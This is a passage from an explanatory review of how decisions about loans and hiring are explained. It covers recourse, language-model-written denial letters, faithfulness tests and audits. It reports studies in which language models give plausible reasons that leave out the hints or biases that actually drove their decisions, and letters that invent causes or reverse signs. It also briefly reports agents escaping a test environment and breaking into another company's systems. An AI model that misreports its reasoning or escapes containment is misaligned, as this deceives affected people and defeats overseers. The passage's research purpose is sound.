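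Aiming above the old cutoff works better but takes more effort. On a dataset of Californian incomes, Jabbari's method of setting personal targets got about half of the rejected applicants accepted when each could make large changes. A single higher target for everyone did about as well with little more than half the average effort. Advice can also be given unevenly. On another income dataset, Jabbari's method recommended action to 84% of the men who could have reached the old cutoff and 67% of the women.

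### Building in a way back, or promising one

Some rejected applicants have no realistic way to change the outcome, so a better search for such changes can't help them. *CERBO* (2026) presents a way of training boosted trees so that a chosen share of rejected applicants, such as 70%, do have one. The method can measure combined effort across features, since raising income and reducing debt together is harder than doing either alone. The lender has to accept some loss of predictive accuracy, and applicants can still rely on a suggested change only if the model stays much the same.

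Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could also agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this more strongly, as a proposal that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. The lender would bear the risk that newer data show such borrowers to be less reliable than it thought, or that the applicant meets the terms without becoming more able to repay. A short deadline limits that risk but excludes people who need longer.

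Such a contract would protect her if the model is retrained or the pass mark rises, but its terms would have to cover more than the feature she is supposed to change. If it promises approval at an income of 50 with "everything else unchanged", and she changes jobs to earn that much, the lender can still refuse her because her length of employment has changed.

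## Reasons written by language models

Computers produce attributions and counterfactuals as numbers, but most applicants need them in sentences. Researchers increasingly leave the writing to large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. In one arrangement, a separate scoring model makes the decision and the language model only puts the attributions into prose, which a lender can compare with the attributions themselves. In the other, the language model both makes the decision, such as whether to interview a job candidate, and writes the reasons. It produces no attributions to compare those reasons with, so researchers need experiments to find out what influenced the decision.

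### From a table of numbers to a letter

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a typical prompt for the model that writes the explanation. The prompt describes the data and explains what a SHAP value means. It gives the applicant's features alongside averages for accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. It instructs the model to write the applicant at most 250 words explaining how each of the three features affected the decision and what to do next, without stating the SHAP values.

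One applicant in the German Credit data had a predicted risk of 70%, against a threshold of 25%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the main reason was the length of the loan, 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. It listed a low checking-account balance second and said the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour. All of this matched the SHAP table.

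Other parts of the letter had no basis in the table. According to the letter, the low balance suggested a limited financial cushion, which "raised concerns" about repayment. But the scoring model was a random forest, which doesn't reason about financial cushions, so the writer model must have supplied that cause from general knowledge about lending. The letter also advised the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months. Nothing in the prompt showed what the forest would do with an 18-month loan, so this advice was a guess. A counterfactual search would have given a tested answer. The letter scored 100% on the study's faithfulness measures, which cover neither the invented cause nor the advice.

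### Three reversed signs

Smaller models make cruder mistakes. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system and had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, write up its attributions. In the case they examined, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%.

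| Factor | Computed effect on risk | Effect according to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan amount | Raised it (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture as the loan's purpose | Lowered it (−0.072) | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it (−0.057) | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it (−0.009) | Raised it |

The text left out the one factor that plainly explains the result, a loan as large as a year's income. It also reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named, although the prompt listed the main factors with their directions. Age was not on that list, but it was in the applicant's profile, which the model also received.

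Pratama and Tseng think the model's general beliefs about credit overrode the numbers. This explanation fits the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the income, since most people would expect a high income to lower the risk. The model may instead have chosen reasons to suit the verdict "high risk". Van den Bulck and colleagues found evidence for both tendencies. In 86% of the sign errors in their study, the writer model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal.

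In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave writer models deliberately altered SHAP tables and saw that general beliefs influenced the models' explanations. The models most often changed the direction of the effect of a student's past failed classes, probably because it is hard to explain how failing more classes could help.

### Checking the prose against the numbers

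Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every feature in the text is among the drivers in the prompt, that every stated direction matches the sign of the attribution, and that the text mentions the largest driver. Their example fails all three checks. A lender could run the checks on every letter and send a fixed template if any check fails. Pratama and Tseng audited only one case, so their result doesn't show how often such letters go wrong.

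To automate the checks, a program has to extract the claims from the prose. In He and Martens's *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model reads the text and fills in a form with the rank, sign and value of each feature. The system compares the form with the SHAP table and returns any errors to the first model for correction. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), the second model itself evaluates the explanation and decides whether to accept it. A comparison with the table is easier to audit because anyone can see which entry didn't match.

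Extracting the claims from the text sometimes introduces errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of these forms by hand and found errors in six. The method also can't catch an invented cause or bad advice, because the SHAP table has no entry to compare them with. A lender can forbid the writer model to give either, and instead take any advice from a counterfactual that the lender has run through the scoring model.

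### Who gets the worse letter

Van den Bulck and colleagues also asked whether some groups get worse explanations than others. They trained random forests on data about German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law school applicants, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, age and race. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset and had five language models write explanations addressed to them.

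Each model wrote letters from prompts that disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or replaced one with that of another group. If the replacement changes the letter, the stated attribute itself has an effect, because the rest of the prompt is the same. If two groups get different letters even when the prompt withholds these attributes, the difference must come from their other features.

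The table shows how often the letters were right about a feature's value, direction and rank when the prompt disclosed the attributes.

| Writer model | Value | Direction | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

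The errors affected women and younger employees more often. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. About half of the women had that much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference (34% correct before, 32% after). The model made the mistake whoever the employee was, but women and younger people were more likely to have one to five years of experience.

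For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, but two of the models invented reasons by presenting favourable features as risks. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class referred to past "challenges" in the students' records.

The label mattered in other cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The disclaimer was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. The letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 also wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls, and its letters to girls became less positive when the prompt called them boys.

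Withholding the attributes removed most of the differences that came from labels, but not those that came from other features. Only the two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups once the prompt withheld the attributes, though a sample of 100 people per dataset can miss small differences. Lenders that want to keep applicants' data on their own computers face a tradeoff, because the smaller models they could run there wrote the least accurate letters.

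### When the language model decides

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its decision can therefore influence that decision, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

Either kind of account can go wrong in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. In its example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. If sex or age affected the answer, an explanation that mentions only their strengths is incomplete.

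AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared three small language models' answers about loan applications with the models' estimates of repayment. The models estimated the probability of repayment for LendingClub loans, and the researchers computed SHAP values for 250 of these estimates, using about 440 model runs for each. They also asked each model whether each feature helps or hurts an application. For the two features they examined closely, the answers mostly matched the SHAP values. However, Google's Gemma 2's answer was that a higher debt-to-income ratio hurts an application, while its estimates tended to rise at high ratios.

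The matches are weak evidence of faithfulness. The question about each feature gave only its name, without describing an applicant, so a model could answer correctly from textbook knowledge about credit. All three models also predicted repayment less accurately than an ordinary boosted-tree model, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.73.

### Planting a cue

A more direct test is to add something to the input that should not matter, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

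In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models mention, in their written reasoning, the cues that influence their answers. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

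Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention the cues that influenced their answers more often than earlier models do, but it cautions that this does not make them highly faithful. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

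A newer study, *Lie to Me* (2026), gives a higher overall figure, but it depends heavily on how the accounts are classified. About 70% acknowledged the hint when Anthropic's model Sonnet classified them, compared with 83% under another automated method. The two methods' results differed most for hints that put social pressure on the model. The exact percentage in any cue test therefore deserves some caution.

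*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is usually what an affected person would see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 98% and 5%. They come from a simple keyword search, but the gap is far too large for search errors to explain. An organisation that stores the reasoning and sends out only the answer may therefore have the real reason on file while the applicant gets an explanation that omits it.

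### Influences that nobody planted

Cue tests use artificial hints, such as a note giving the correct answer, that real applications don't contain. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences already present in decisions on hiring, loans and university admission. A language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing. For each factor, the researchers produced versions of many applications with and without it, then compared seven models' decisions on the two versions.

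They reported a factor as a hidden influence if it passed two tests. It had to change the approval rate by more than chance would explain, and the model could cite it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. These are some of their results for loans:

| Model | Change to the application | Change in approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 points |
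| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority religion | +3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Signs of good English | +4.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | +2.8 points |
| QwQ-32B | Minority-sounding name | +2.2 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a single sentence about religion. The rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval stated that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across all the loan pairs where this change flipped the decision, only 12% of the model's responses cited religion.

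The effects are small, and nearly all the demographic ones favoured women and minorities, though the researchers warn that other details in the applications may have affected the direction. Each model gave only one response to each version, and a language model can decide the same case differently on two runs. A different decision on one pair of versions therefore doesn't prove that religion decided that application, and the evidence comes from the average over 2,500 applications.

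To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and never reported a stated one as hidden. It does not count a factor as stated when the model merely repeats it from the application, but it does when the model mentions the factor only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details, in one case calling them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the denial would mislead an applicant more than silence would, but the method would not report the detail as a hidden factor.

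Reasoning that looks fair gives an auditor only weak evidence that the decision is fair. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the output, with most correlations below 0.6.

### Editing the reasoning

A researcher can test whether a model's written reasons affected its verdict by changing the reasoning and letting the model finish from there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with meaningless filler or inserted a mistake. If the model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that reasoning. The edits often changed the answer on some tasks and rarely did on others. On most tasks, larger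 models depended less on what they had written.

This is a particular problem for decisions about people. A model may need written steps to solve a long equation, but it can approve or reject a loan application without them. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

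An explanation can pass the edit test and still omit what led to the decision. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, the remarks about debt may well have driven the verdict, so that deleting them would have changed it. But religion could still have determined which remarks the model wrote, and the explanation would not mention it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to look for bias that a model's written reasons don't mention. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, assess eight résumés for an IT job under different names, and generated 500 reasoning texts for each version. They grouped sentences with similar content, estimated how much each group affected the decision, and compared how often it appeared when the name suggested a Black woman and when it suggested a White man. A remark that lowers a candidate's chances and appears mainly under one kind of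 name could carry a bias, even if it mentions neither race nor sex. Because the model writes all the alternatives itself, the method avoids testing it on edited sentences that it would never have produced. The method needs hundreds of runs per résumé, which is practical for an audit but not for explaining a decision to every candidate who asks.

### Does an omission make the account false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers read too much into the cue test. An account can omit a hint and still describe other steps that led to the answer, and some accounts that fail the cue test pass other tests of faithfulness. The evidence includes the share of questions that got at least one faithful account when each was run several times. When the hint was that a professor favoured an answer, this share rose sharply with the number of runs, so a single run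 that omits the hint may just be brief. The share hardly rose when hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

The reply therefore holds only for some cues. The automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. An applicant gets only one letter, so it helps her little that another run of the model would have included the real reason.

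*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations can still help predict what a model will do when its inputs change. In the worst failures, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In a dataset on breast cancer recurrence, these failures were most closely associated with changes to whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changes to the degree of malignancy, the most influential feature, carried no particular extra risk. The explanations may therefore have been more reliable about the main factor than about a lesser one, although this is a single dataset.

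How much an omission matters depends on what is missing. If a model refuses the $12,000 car loan mainly because of credit utilization and slightly because of the applicant's informal writing style, she can still find the incorrectly recorded card limit from an account that names only utilization. If her religion changed the decision, an entirely accurate account of her debts could still omit the one fact she would need to challenge the refusal.

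## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In the experiments on language models, researchers alter part of the text and check whether the decision changes. They test attributions and lists of reasons in much the same way. They alter the applicant's record, run the model again, and compare the new score with what the explanation implies. Researchers use several formulas for this comparison, and which of two explanations rates better can depend on the formula.

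### Three measures

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the problem with three common measures: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In each, x is the applicant's record and s is the model's score in favour of the outcome. For a refused loan, a higher s means stronger support for refusal.

Infidelity applies to attributions. It compares the change in score that they predict with the change that occurs:

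infidelity = E[ ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

I is a random change to the record, drawn from a set of changes the tester chose. φ · I is the predicted effect, found by multiplying each feature's attribution by the size of its change and adding the results. E is the average over many draws. An infidelity of zero is perfect.

The other two measures apply to a list R of named features without numbers:

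sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when the tester removes everything except the named features. The fall is small if those features were enough to produce the outcome, so a lower figure is better. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the tester removes the named features themselves. A higher figure is better here, because the score falls a lot if the outcome depended on them. Researchers first used both measures on text, where a tester can delete words. A credit model needs a value for every feature, so the tester has to replace the removed values with values from a reference case. The result depends on the choice of reference case, as Shapley values do.

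### Two measures, opposite rankings

Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.8 × (A or B) + 0.2 × C, where A is a late payment, B is a debt in collection and C is high credit utilization. Either A or B adds 0.8, and having both adds nothing more. An applicant with all three scores 1.0.

| Reasons named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
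| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the lender may name only one reason, high utilization is better on comprehensiveness and the late payment is better on sufficiency. Removing high utilization changes the score, but removing the late payment doesn't, because the debt in collection still adds 0.8. The late payment alone, however, accounts for most of the score, while high utilization alone accounts for little. If the lender may name two reasons, the better choice still depends on the measure. The late payment and the debt in collection are better together on comprehensiveness, while the late payment and high utilization are better together on sufficiency.

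Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations differently depending on which features are removed, so the tester's choice can decide which one scores better. The Shapley values for this applicant are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A second set of attributions measures the effect of removing each feature on its own, which gives 0, 0 and 0.2. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the second set has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.11. If the tester removes two at a time, the Shapley values still have 0.11, but the second set has 0.21 because it wrongly implies that removing both A and B will change nothing.

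Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of the three measures. Their example has four features and three explanations, each best on one measure. The model's score in this example never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement doesn't depend on unusual model behavior.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To find out where the measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues split each one into three parts. The comparisons are the altered records on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule determines what counts in the explanation's favour on each record. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form, including these four:

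| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the record | Squared error of the predicted change, counted as a penalty | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced | Actual fall in score, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Fall in score | None needed, as there is one comparison |
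| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Fall in score, counted as a penalty | None needed |

If a lender's software doubles every attribution by mistake, the infidelity changes but the faithfulness correlation does not, because correlation ignores scale. That error may be acceptable if the lender sends applicants only a ranked list of reasons, but not if it tells them how many points they lost for each factor.

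Shanklin and colleagues conclude from this analysis that faithfulness is not fully specified until someone decides what the explanation will be used for. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and "late payment" on its own does not. It could mean that the lender would have approved the loan without the late payment, that the late payment was enough for a refusal, or that it added more to the score than anything else. In the example, the first claim is false. The second is true if the lender refuses at a risk of, say, 0.7. The third is true only in a sense, because the late payment shares its 0.8 with the debt in collection.

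How an explanation will be used can narrow the choice. An applicant who suspects an error in her file needs to know whether correcting it would change the outcome, so the first claim matters most to her. A supervisor checking whether the lender had adequate grounds might care more about the second. Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to US denial notices and find that the purpose of the notice settles only some of the choices. Their analysis covers only attributions and lists of features, and it leaves out tests that retrain the model.

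### Are some measures simply unreliable?

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. They trained decision trees on image datasets and took explanations directly from the trees, so they knew the explanations were correct. After scoring these explanations with the four measures, they concluded that the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

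Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other. The explanation method that came first on one measure often came last on another, and some results depended heavily on settings that the measures' inventors had not documented. Measures for written explanations can also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures disagreed on 48% of a set of commonsense questions, on average across four language models.

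Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree over A, B and C because they test different claims. Unreliability can't explain the disagreement, since every figure in that example is exact. But the three-part analysis doesn't justify a measure whose result depends on an undocumented setting, or on how a model reacts to altered inputs unlike anything it saw in training. That dependence is measurement error, and choosing a better claim to test won't remove it.

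One way to detect such error is to compare pairs of explanations when the better one is already known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a measure's diagnosticity as

D(F) = P( F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v )

A faithfulness measure that does no better than chance has a diagnosticity of 0.5. In practice, the test for diagnosticity compares explanations from established methods with random ones. This identifies useless measures, but a measure could pass and still be unable to distinguish between two reasonable explanations, as a lender choosing between reasons would need it to do.

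Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures and the disagreements among them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* favors standards that state what each measure tests and where it fails over a search for one universal score. Both suggestions help only if the lender chooses the measures in advance, because otherwise it can compute many and publish only the most favorable result.

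### Models whose reasons are known

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using a model they built themselves, so they know how it makes decisions. They run the explanation method on that model and check whether the explanations match how it actually makes decisions.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine an outcome in the world from the features that influence the model, either of which could count as the "right answer" for an explanation. Faithfulness concerns only the latter. For example, LIME showed that a classifier of newsgroup posts about religion relied on words from message headers. That explanation was faithful to the classifier, even though those words have nothing to do with religion.

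The cleanest way to test faithfulness is to write the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a collection of such tests, modelled on software unit tests. *WOMBAT* (2026) does the same for chemistry, using hand-built models that detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule. A perfect explanation therefore ranks those atoms above all the others. Integrated Gradients, two other gradient methods and sampled SHAP values did well on average. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were designed for networks that process molecules and similar structures, mostly did no better than chance. Even the good methods were seldom perfect, and only Integrated Gradients, in one of its settings, came close with any consistency.

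Testers who train a model on artificial data instead of writing it by hand have to assume that it learned what they intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and trained networks to name the shape. The networks were right about 99% of the time, so the paper infers that they used the shape and not the background. That is plausible, but accuracy doesn't show which part of the shape they used. A network might tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and an explanation highlighting only that corner would then be faithful but get a low mark.

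Knowing a model's formula may not be enough to determine the right explanation either. In the late-payment example, the whole formula is known, but the two best-known measures still disagree. The right attributions are easier to determine when the formula is a sum of separate terms, but they still depend on the reference used for comparison. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every case, since the same lender can have different reasons for its decisions on two applicants. Many of these tests also check only the order and sign of the features. A model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 would then have the same correct explanation as one with 0.5 and 0.3, although the first feature matters more in the first model.

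A known-answer test is a simple way for a lender to catch mistakes in its own explanation software. The lender can temporarily replace its model with a points scorecard, calculate the shortfalls by hand, and check that the software returns the same reasons in the same order. This would expose a reversed sign or the wrong reference group. It wouldn't show that the software works equally well on the real model, which may have hundreds of trees and strongly correlated features.

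### When the lender gains from a false reason

All these tests assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be true. A lender that discriminates has a reason to give a false explanation, because a true one would be evidence against it.

LIME and SHAP can be fooled because a model can treat real applicants one way and the unrealistic altered records another. The explanation then describes behaviour that no applicant encounters. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with models built to judge people only by race or sex, using data on reoffending, crime rates in US communities and German loan applicants. After they disguised the models, LIME nearly always named a harmless feature as the main reason, and SHAP did so in most cases. Comparing the models' actual decisions across groups would have revealed the discrimination immediately.

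The same disguise can defeat faithfulness tests that use altered records. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten of these models and scored the true explanation, which named race or sex, against false ones that named a harmless feature. They used two common measures, PGI and PGU, which record how much the output changes when a tester alters the features ranked most important and least important, respectively. In 10 of the 20 tests, the true explanation did not score better than the false ones.

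In tests by its developers, AXE ranked the true explanation first every time. It uses only real records. For each person, it finds the people most similar on the feature the explanation names and checks whether their outcomes predict this person's outcome. On one of the German credit models, explanations that named the applicant's sex scored 1.00 and those that named the harmless feature scored 0.68.

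AXE can make an explanation look faithful when it names a feature the model never used. If a model uses only race, and postcode closely follows race, then postcode also predicts the model's decisions and gets a high score. Conditional replacement in SHAP has the same defect.

### Choosing among defensible explanations

A lender may not need to disguise its model to get the explanation it wants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for errors in her own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. A refused applicant who may contest the decision is in an adversarial setting. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the reasons the applicant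 is given. The lender can try several reasonable combinations and send the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

In their experiments, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German Credit data. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. On medical data, the SHAP values of a 96% accurate classifier were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so an outsider could not have seen from the explanation whether the model had learned anything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also warns that choosing among valid counterfactuals lets a company make its model look fairer than it is, a practice known as fairwashing.

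Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are useless or harmful in adversarial settings. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. With that access, she no longer needs the explanation, because she can test directly whether the model treats groups differently. Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this.

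Their advice is sound for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less useful to an applicant who can't run the model and wants to know about one decision. A test across thousands of people may show that a lender treats women and men alike without revealing that it refused one woman because of an incorrect card limit. For her, the better remedy is to require the lender to fix the method, settings and reference before it sees any applications. An examiner can then check whether the lender kept to them.

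### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor who checks individual explanations should pick the cases herself. She needs the decision records, the model version that made each decision, and the explanation program with its settings. With these she can rerun the model on a refused application, confirm the score, recompute the reasons and compare them with those in the applicant's letter. She can then change a feature named in the letter and see whether the score moves. If she can only query the lender's current model through its website, she can't tell whether that model refused the applicant, or whether the lender treats her queries differently from real applications.

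Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor's access to the model helps with this last problem. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained other networks to act as the auditor and spot the swapped answers. When the auditor had only the final decisions, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the model's last inner layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer closest to the input raised it by another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

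The results were different when the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own network was large enough. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain the information needed to compare averages. So a regulator looking for discrimination may do well with many queries and little access if the company answers honestly. But a regulator who suspects false answers needs to see inside the model. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's model.

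An auditor's test can also miss types of deception it wasn't designed to catch. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on new types. More training examples often slightly lowered the AUC on new types.

Companies resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites arguments that meaningful oversight requires at least the ability to query a model, and notes that access to its inner workings is often unrealistic. Goyal and colleagues describe a narrow audit at OpenAI, held after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's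 offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible when an auditor relies on post-hoc explanations without inspecting the model, even if everyone can see the model's predictions. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing an audit that withstands sophisticated manipulation is still an open problem.

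### Proving an explanation without showing the model

A lender can use cryptography to prove that it followed the agreed method while keeping its model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME, built from two standard tools. A commitment is a short code computed from secret data. Nobody can read the data from the code, and the owner can't later substitute other data that match it. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets its recipient check that someone carried out a stated calculation correctly on secret data, without learning anything else about the data.

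The system works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public, and commits to a secret random number.
2. The applicant submits her data with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of her record LIME will use, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
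4. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

A proof can show that the lender explained a decision with the model that made it, not a more respectable one, and didn't change LIME's settings for a troublesome applicant. Without such a proof, applicants would have to collect many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions, which no individual can realistically do.

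Ordinary calculations become slow inside a zero-knowledge proof, so Yadav and colleagues took some shortcuts. For instance, the proof only shows that the line the lender found is very close to the best-fitting one, which takes less work than repeating LIME's search for it.

Creating a proof for a small neural network, with 300 altered copies per applicant, took at most about 90 seconds on a 64-processor server. Checking the proof took 0.12 seconds, and the file was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant called BorderLIME finds the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there, which can give more meaningful reasons. BorderLIME took 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent version of ordinary LIME.

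A minute and a half is well within the thirty days that a US lender has to send a notice, but a lender with 1,000 refusals a day would keep one such server busy for 25 hours. The models were also tiny, with two layers of 16 units each or forests of five or six trees. The proof has to cover a run of the model on every altered copy, so a commercial credit model with hundreds of trees would probably take far more computing time. Converting the networks' weights to the simpler numbers that the proof software accepts also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

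A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but Yadav and colleagues state that this doesn't make the explanation faithful. If the lender trained the model so that LIME would produce a misleadingly harmless explanation, the proof would still be valid. Preventing this requires a further proof about how the lender trained the model, which *ExpProof* does not provide. Other researchers are working on such proofs, including *ZKBoost* (2026) for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Even with a training proof, a lender could follow an approved procedure on biased data.

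LIME's weaknesses also remain, since a commitment stops the lender from changing the width of the neighbourhood later but doesn't make it a good choice. The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a knock-out rule or a loan officer who overrides the score. It doesn't check the applicant's data either, so the proof for the $12,000 car loan would be valid even though the utilization figure was wrong.

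## From credit score to denial notice

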